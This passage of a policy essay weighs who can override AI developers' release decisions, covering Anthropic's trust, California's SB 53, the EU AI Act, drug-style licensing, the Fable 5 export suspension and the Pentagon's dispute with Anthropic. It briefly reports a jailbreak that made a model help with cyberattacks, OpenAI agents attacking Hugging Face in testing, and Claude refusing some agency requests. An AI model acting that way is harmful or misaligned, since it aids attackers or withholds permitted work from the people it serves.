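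However, somebody first has to decide whether the comparison played a major role. In the release case, the chief executive might have two reasons for going ahead: she thinks the safeguards are good enough, and a rival already sells a similar model with none. She needs the trustees' approval only if she relies mainly on the second reason, so she has an incentive to overstate her confidence in the safeguards, whose adequacy the safety team disputes.

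In April 2026, the trustees gained some power to check such claims. They can now demand an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. They can also declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much. If the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, that declaration automatically triggers an external review. These powers reveal more evidence but don't let the trustees stop a release.

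The trustees have less say over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. So the board could abolish the trustees' right to approve risk reports even if all five trustees objected. The trustees' remedy would again be to replace directors.

### Can trustees protect the public?

The trust's main advantage is its financial independence. If a release adds $10 billion to Anthropic's revenue, the trustees gain nothing, because their share pays no dividends and they can't sell it. Executives and testers who own shares stand to gain from the release. The trustees are also better placed than a regulator to hear about problems before a release.

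The trustees are less clearly qualified to understand what they hear. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That description could also fit the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both groups know how large institutions fail, but they need specialists to judge whether a model's safeguards work, and most of the specialists they meet will work for Anthropic.

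The trustees are independent of the share price, but not necessarily of the founders. The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He notes that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. It could do both, because people who share the founders' view of AI will take its dangers seriously but may be slow to notice when the founders are wrong. Letting a university or a court choose new trustees would reduce this risk, though outsiders might pick people who know even less about AI.

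All this is harder to judge because, as of early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party. loops pointed out that the voting agreement might require the trust to elect certain directors, and thought the share offering might make both documents public. Some secrecy about models is reasonable, because a published account of a weakness could help an attacker, but publishing the rules for removing a trustee seems much less likely to do so.

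The people a release would endanger cannot remove a trustee. Bernanke, one of the trustees, also made decisions that voters could not reverse when he chaired the Federal Reserve, but Congress had set the bank's goals, questioned him in public and could change the law. The trustees have no comparable accountability to the public. They got their task from Anthropic, and although they can speak up for the public's interests, the public hasn't authorised them to accept a risk on its behalf. As with a safety team, their refusal therefore carries more moral weight than their approval. Anthropic would lose money if they refused a release, but the company created the trust to make such refusals possible.

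As far as the public knows, neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee has ever overruled management on a release. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, most recently the chief executive of Novartis in April 2026. The committee may have had a part in OpenAI's pauses that year. Both bodies may also influence releases without overruling anyone, if managers avoid proposing releases they expect to be rejected. But managers may equally have learned that nobody will object. Outsiders could begin to tell which is true if both companies published each objection these bodies raised and what management did about it, even a year later and with the technical details removed.

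## Regulators with the power to block a release

A regulator gets its power from a legislature. It can use that power on every developer in the market, including those that made no safety commitments, while Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation have power only over their own companies.

A regulator can enforce a promise the developer has made, impose a stricter rule than the developer chose, or require a licence before anyone may sell the model. The last two can be overrides, but enforcing a promise normally is not. The powers also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing, as in the release case, where it has not ruled.

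| Power | Example | If the regulator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the developer's promise | California's attorney general, under SB 53 | The sale goes ahead, and the company escapes a penalty even if it broke its word |
| Imposing a stricter rule | The European Commission, under the AI Act | The sale goes ahead |
| Licensing in advance | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for medicines | The sale cannot start |

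### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies mainly to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company must explain, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how it judges its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how far it relies on outside testers, and how it protects its model weights.

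California's legislators chose these topics but let each company decide how to address them. A developer could probably comply with the law even with a poor framework whose thresholds were so high that no model would ever reach them.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. It can make a material change without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The chief executive in the release case could apparently delete the promise, sell the model the next day and publish her justification four weeks later. She couldn't do this in complete secrecy, because the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance.

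If a developer broke a safety commitment without first amending it, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53 for up to $1 million per violation. A developer just large enough for the law to cover takes in that much revenue in about 18 hours. SB 53 gives no official the power to order a model off the market. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

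Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 as proof that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". A kinder reading is that a careful company promises the state only what it is certain to deliver and is more ambitious elsewhere. Either way, the effect on the public is the same, because the company can drop a pledge that appears only in its voluntary policy without owing the state a justification.

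Congress could also take this power away from California. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, June 2026). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it would cover laws on developing AI but not laws on deploying it, so it might well apply to SB 53. In return, the bill would require developers to undergo independent audits.

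### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that don't depend on what a developer has promised. They are strictest for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It has to go through several steps before it can get a model off the market:

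1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information, sometimes after an informal dialogue.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint outside experts. A warning from the EU's scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation.
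3. The Commission can then ask the provider to meet its legal duties, or to reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect.
4. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.
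5. If the provider refuses a measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

After the fourth step, a developer could no longer drop its pledge by amending its own policy, as Anthropic did.

In the release case, the Commission could act even if the chief executive had kept every promise. The AI Act doesn't require its approval before a release, though, so she would not have to wait. The Commission could remove the model only from the European market, and an attacker elsewhere could still use it to make a pathogen that spread to Europe. A recall would achieve little if the developer had published the weights. The act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In December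 2026 the enforcement powers were only four months old, and a contested case that went through every step would probably take longer.

### Drug approval as a model for AI

In spring 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested drug approval as a template for regulating AI. In June, Amodei compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and medicines, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). The think tank Third Way describes a version of this approach in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, would filter out models too dangerous to release.

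In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress required companies to show that a new drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

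Today a company first asks the FDA for permission to test its drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency stops it. Trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits its data, which the agency's reviewers can reanalyse. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within about ten months of accepting it.

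Two features of the FDA's drug approval system would suit AI well. The seller bears the burden of proof, as in the release case. The FDA's control also begins before the sale, when the first volunteer takes the drug. An AI regulator with similar powers could intervene while a developer was still training a model or trying it out on its own staff.

The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, doctors can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Three thousand failed attacks on a model's safeguards don't justify a similar conclusion, because the next attacker can study the failures and try something else, and anyone who succeeds can share the method. A general-purpose model also lacks the stated purpose and dose that a drug has.

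A licensing agency would also need tests that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this gap in a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed in June. OpenAI had worked out how federal law would displace state law in far more detail than how to measure danger, define thresholds or set up the bodies that assess models. The Institute concluded that most of what would make the regime function "has yet to be built". An AI version of the FDA would have the same problem, which is a reason to start building it but also to expect arbitrary decisions in its first years.

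In *AI #167*, Zvi calls the FDA "the actual worst option" unless the aim is to strangle or pause American AI without similar action from China. A ten-month review would be hard on AI companies, since the leaders are only months apart. But a legislature can copy drug law's burden of proof and set a shorter deadline, and the objection is much weaker against a review that takes 30 days.

### What the voluntary American review cannot do

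President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that set up a review of frontier models before release. The order surprised people who had followed his administration. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that the administration had mocked the same idea when it came from President Biden's officials. The order asks developers to hand over new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety reports that several bodies share the testing, including the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and that CAISI did not get the central role.

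The review is voluntary, and the order doesn't let the reviewers block a model's release once the 30 days are over. The public may not learn what the reviewers found, because officials reportedly told CAISI within days of the order to stop publishing its evaluations. In the release case, the review could help the chief executive find a fault she had missed, but it couldn't settle her dispute with the safety team.

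Testing a model with the government before release does not assure the developer that the government will let it stay online. Anthropic spent weeks testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others before launching the model on June 9, but the government forced it offline three days later.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to two models, including people inside the United States and the company's own employees. The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version that lacked the strictest safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18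 days, and users regained access on July 1.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for something other companies may still export freely. His legal basis was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation about foreign military intelligence.

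American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses a chatbot receives its answers, not its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter required a licence for the models themselves and identified no controlled answers. If the department was worried about answers Fable might give in future, it also had to contend with its own export bureau's statement that potential access does not count as releasing technology.

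According to the Center for AI Safety, the government reportedly acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that made Fable help with cyberattacks. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by Zvi, quotes Anthropic's reply that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. The Center's newsletter counters that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for public release, and Fable was the same model behind safeguards. The jailbreak's severity therefore mattered a great deal, but outsiders could not check it.

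*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer at Centre Law Group, finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that if officials feared foreigners were gaining dangerous abilities, it made sense to stop the exports first and settle the technical argument later. That is a good defence of a short block, but only if somebody does settle the argument. Here, the two sides negotiated instead. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much wider aim than fixing a jailbreak.

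This override was stricter than Anthropic's own commitments, which the company believed it had met. The Center for AI Safety describes it as the first time the administration had ordered a company to restrict access to a model. The federal government stopped a release in 2026 using an export law rather than the review it had set up for the purpose.

### Amodei's and Altman's proposals of November 30

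On June 10, two days before the Fable letter, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He limited this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. InfoCom notes that he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

In his essay of November 30, Amodei goes further and proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that the government should be able to block internal training and internal use as well as commercial releases, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. The Fable letter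 would not have met his standard that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

The speed limit would bar a developer from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period substantially. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it took effect in January 2027. Lifland calls the estimate highly uncertain and would prefer a longer waiting period.

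Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also says that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. A developer would then remain responsible even after a regulator approved its release.

Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls, because so little is known about how to measure these risks. He still thinks officials would be better than companies at weighing the public's interests against the companies' own. The two men may disagree less than it seems, because a decision can be contested without being arbitrary or secret. An agency that published its evidence and explained why it considered 12 successful attacks in 200 too many would still have critics, but they could dispute its specific evidence and reasoning.

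Altman's essay appeared the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also proposes two principles. The first would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

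Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't give that decision to any public body. They also don't say who would check the safeguards or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limits. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic essays is that OpenAI would leave the decision to an agreement among developers, while Anthropic would leave it to the law. The article adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

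An agreement among developers could start before Congress passes a law, and it could include companies in several countries. But everyone making the decisions would be selling the product, and a company that left the agreement to get ahead would face no penalty. Rivals who agree to limit what they sell may also break competition law unless a government permits it. In the release case, the chief executive would have one more standard to interpret, and the other chief executives interpreting it would have the same reason as she did to be generous.

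Some legislators think both essays ask for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Elected politicians, rather than a regulator, would decide whether to allow superintelligent AI, but someone would still have to determine which models counted as superintelligent.

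### A mandate, reasons and courts

A regulator's best claim to authority is that an elected legislature gave it the job, which is not true of a safety team or a board of trustees. But that authority covers only what the legislature decided. In 1996, the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes under the general drug law. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power, although it accepted that tobacco was a grave threat to health. Congress granted the power in 2009. An agency that used an old law to block AI models could lose in court for the same reason, however dangerous the models were.

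American courts now examine agencies' claims of authority more closely. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political significance, and a ban on a leading AI model might qualify. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. This last limit is weak in practice, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for breaching it since 1935.

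These limits create a problem for anyone drafting an AI law. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, for not writing today's technical standards into law, since they would soon be out of date. But leaving more open also means that Congress decides less. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which gives an official almost no guidance on how likely the catastrophe must be. If Congress set the tolerable level of danger itself and left only the tests to the agency, the agency could update the tests as often as every month without Congress having to revise the standard, which would go out of date slowly.

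Courts can also check an agency's reasons. In 1981, the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers sued, and in *State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had doubts about the seat belts but never explained why it did not require airbags. In this kind of review, which lawyers call hard look review, judges ask whether the agency examined the evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem, stuck to the factors the legislature had in mind and explained how it got from the facts to its conclusion. They don't ask whether they would have made the same decision.

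*State Farm* concerned a decision to relax a safety rule, so hard look review protects the public as well as companies. If the regulator in the release case permitted the sale without addressing the safety team's finding, a court could send the decision back, provided someone had the right to sue. It could do the same if the regulator blocked the model because of the chief executive's politics.

Judges are much less likely to catch a wrong forecast. In a case about nuclear waste, decided the same month as *State Farm*, the Supreme Court said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. If the regulator put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the developer put it at 0.1%, a court would probably accept either figure if it came with a reasoned explanation. Hard look review would therefore have helped most with Anthropic's complaint in June that it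 had been given no details. But Congress exempted most decisions under the export control act from this kind of review. Anthropic could probably have argued in court that the department had exceeded its powers, but not simply that its reasons were poor.

### Capture, expertise, speed and politics

Regulators often come to serve the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is to be expected, because an industry gains a great deal from favourable rules while each member of the public loses only a little. The aircraft industry, one of Amodei's models for AI, shows how it can happen. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the agency grounded the plane two days after China did.

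A captured AI regulator could demand tests that only the leading developers could afford. Legislators can reduce this danger by covering only the most expensive models, as California did. A captured regulator could also approve whatever those developers built. To guard against that, legislators can require the agency to publish its reasons and let outsiders challenge approvals as well as refusals. Capture would still be possible, but the alternative is to leave the release decision to the developer's chief executive, whose job is already to serve the company's interests.

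Governments also have trouble hiring people who understand frontier models. Interconnects predicts that releases will be "judged on vibes by an executive branch with minimal technical talent". The draft House bill would give CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of the new safety regime, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). That money would help, but developers can still pay engineers far more. If the law puts the burden of proof on developers, the regulator needs enough experts to tell good evidence from bad and to repeat the most important tests, but they don't have to know the model as well as its makers do. The FDA has this kind of expertise in drugs, although it doesn't develop them.

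Hard look review makes agencies slower, because officials who expect a lawsuit spend months preparing for it. The Commerce Department was able to stop Fable within three days of its launch partly because it skipped that preparation. A legislature could allow a fast block that expired after, say, 30 days unless the agency published its evidence and gave the developer a hearing. The agency could then act within hours in an emergency, and a developer blocked on mere suspicion would lose at most a month. Full reviews could also be faster. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. Critics say an agency partly funded by the industry it regulates is easier to capture, so a flat levy on all large developers, paid whatever the agency decides, would be safer for AI.

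Political direction is harder to judge, because some of it is legitimate. Voters can change a regulator's priorities only through the politicians they elect, so an agency that ignored a new government's view of acceptable risk would be less accountable to the public. But a minister can also overrule an agency on the facts. In 2011, the FDA concluded that girls of any age could safely use an emergency contraceptive, Plan B One-Step, without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the agency to keep the prescription requirement for girls under 17. In 2013, a federal judge found that she had acted for political reasons and ordered the agency to lift it.

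The judge could see that the secretary had overruled the FDA's scientific conclusion because the agency had already put it on record. An AI regulator would be more exposed to political pressure if its findings stayed secret. Under the House draft, the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, so the official who signed the Fable letter could choose the person who judges the next model. To keep the facts separate from the politics, a legislature could require the agency to publish its finding before the secretary decides, and the secretary to give written reasons for departing from it.

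## Governments that want safeguards removed

In March 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The demand came from the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War and was one of Anthropic's customers. In June 2026, the government instead tightened access to one of the company's models, forcing Claude Fable 5 offline.

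### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military some uses it did not allow ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

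Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model the Pentagon was already running. The restrictions were contract terms, so they depended on the Pentagon's compliance.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except the two on weapons and surveillance. Amodei defended the weapons restriction by saying that Claude could not yet control weapons reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that AI made possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was never written to address. Tests could show whether he was right about the weapons, but the surveillance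 question is about what the law should forbid.

On January 9, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

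On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 4, formal letters designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

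Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to provide models for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a further deal, reportedly without the limits Anthropic had wanted. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". His word alone is weak evidence, because he was criticising a rival that had just won his customer. But employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

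### Two rulings on two laws

A supply-chain risk normally means that someone could tamper with a product before it reaches the buyer, as when a foreign intelligence service hides code in a router. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Lin struck one down on August 27, 2026. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

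| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they must do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
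| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the government should have heard it first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| What the ruling covers | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott | Exclusion from the Pentagon's systems and contract work |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Lin held that a company openly enforcing its contract is not an adversary intent on sabotage. FASCSA covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must mean something as sinister as sabotage, but Katsas held that it need not. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown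 With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the company had "noble intentions" in doing so, but he did not think this mattered under the law.

Henderson thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions. She warned that a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her warning is persuasive because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading the secretary could exclude any of them once a refusal threatened to hinder the military. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its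 ruling, although Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

The judges also disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the laws doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and had praised its work. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael then complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it had not punished Anthropic during the company's years of campaigning for AI safety, and had acted only after Anthropic rejected its terms. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that explanation. Lin had stronger evidence of retaliation because she was also judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, and both men had attacked the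 company's ideology when they announced them.

Both courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Michael had warned of hidden backdoors, but the government later abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority still found a risk because Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply altered versions. Lin had pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Such tests can miss a well-hidden fault, whether the model comes from Anthropic or a rival.

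Two incidents supported the majority's concern. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Then an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael did not name any step Anthropic had taken to stop the use. A commander might still reasonably worry about a supplier that raises questions after an operation, but neither incident shows that Claude would fail during one.

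Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case before either the same panel or the full court. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by late November. Until it does, contractors can't use Claude in the Pentagon work that the surviving designation covers, but Lin's ruling lets them use it elsewhere.

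### The argument from elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Elected officials answer to the public for what the military does, and suppliers do not.
2. A supplier that forbids lawful uses puts its own judgement in place of the officials'.
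3. On military matters, the judgement of those who answer to the public should prevail.
4. Therefore, the supplier should yield.

The first premise, which draws on the equality argument for democracy, is mostly true. Voters elected Trump, who appointed Hegseth with the Senate's approval, and nobody outside Anthropic can vote Amodei out. But the public can hold officials accountable only for what it knows about, and much military and intelligence work is secret. Americans could not vote against the National Security Agency's bulk collection of their phone records until a leak revealed it in 2013.

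Government lawyers and a secret court had approved that programme, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. For years, a supplier bound to permit all lawful uses would in practice have had to accept the executive's reading of the law. It could have sued only if it knew what the agency was doing, and Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

A use can also be lawful because no legislature has considered it. American police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, yet government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. Analysts could never read all of this data, but an AI system could combine it with other records to profile almost everyone. Congress wrote most of the relevant law before that was possible. Stone and Mittelstadt's view that a new power over people needs fresh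 authorisation applies to government departments as much as to companies.

There is also little law on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule is a directive it first issued in 2012, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite that directive, just as Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy. A promise from the Pentagon to obey the law therefore gives little protection on this subject, because the Pentagon writes much of the rule itself.

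Hegseth's demand was an executive policy. Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to accept every lawful use, and a memo from the defence secretary carries less democratic authority than an act that legislators have debated and passed. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had given him no such power, even though he was the elected commander-in-chief in wartime.

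The second premise depends on what else the government can buy. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to build autonomous weapons or monitor Americans, but it did not stop the Pentagon from doing either without Claude. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, which undermines his claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto. The claim would be much stronger if only one company made a model good enough for the task, or if the military could not replace that model quickly. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, so it had some of this leverage in early 2026.

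The premise would also be stronger if Anthropic wanted to approve individual missions. Michael said that in December 2025 the company's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission in an emergency. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond the usage policy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". If both sides agree on a general ban before any fighting starts, commanders can plan around it. Case-by-case exceptions are more flexible, but they involve the company in operational decisions.

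The third premise is right about what the military may do, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Officials can have the final say over military operations without having a right to every company's help. In 2016, the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of its products to stop American states from using them in executions. Elected legislators in those states had chosen to make capital punishment lawful, but Pfizer remained free to refuse, and the states looked for other suppliers and methods. The argument also needs the premise that a supplier has a duty to sell for any lawful purpose, and American law generally imposes no such duty.

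### Buying elsewhere, punishing a refusal and compelling supply

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else without overriding the supplier's commitment. Anthropic still keeps its promise, and the government still gets a model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic never disputed this. The surviving designation goes further than an ordinary change of supplier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. A customer may reasonably tell its contractors not to build an unwanted model into its systems, but it can do so without officially labelling the maker a security risk.

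A government can still defeat the purpose of the commitment by buying elsewhere. If a rival sells the Pentagon a model for mass surveillance, Americans are no better protected than if Anthropic had sold it. By refusing, Anthropic stays out of the surveillance but doesn't prevent it. The same weakness led the company to abandon its promise to pause alone.

Punishing a refusal makes the commitment more expensive to keep. Hegseth's boycott would have cut Anthropic off from companies whose business with it was unrelated to the military. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it half to all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. This pressure did not override the commitment, since Anthropic could still refuse and did. If it had given in, it would have amended its own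 terms, and the government could have said the company chose to.

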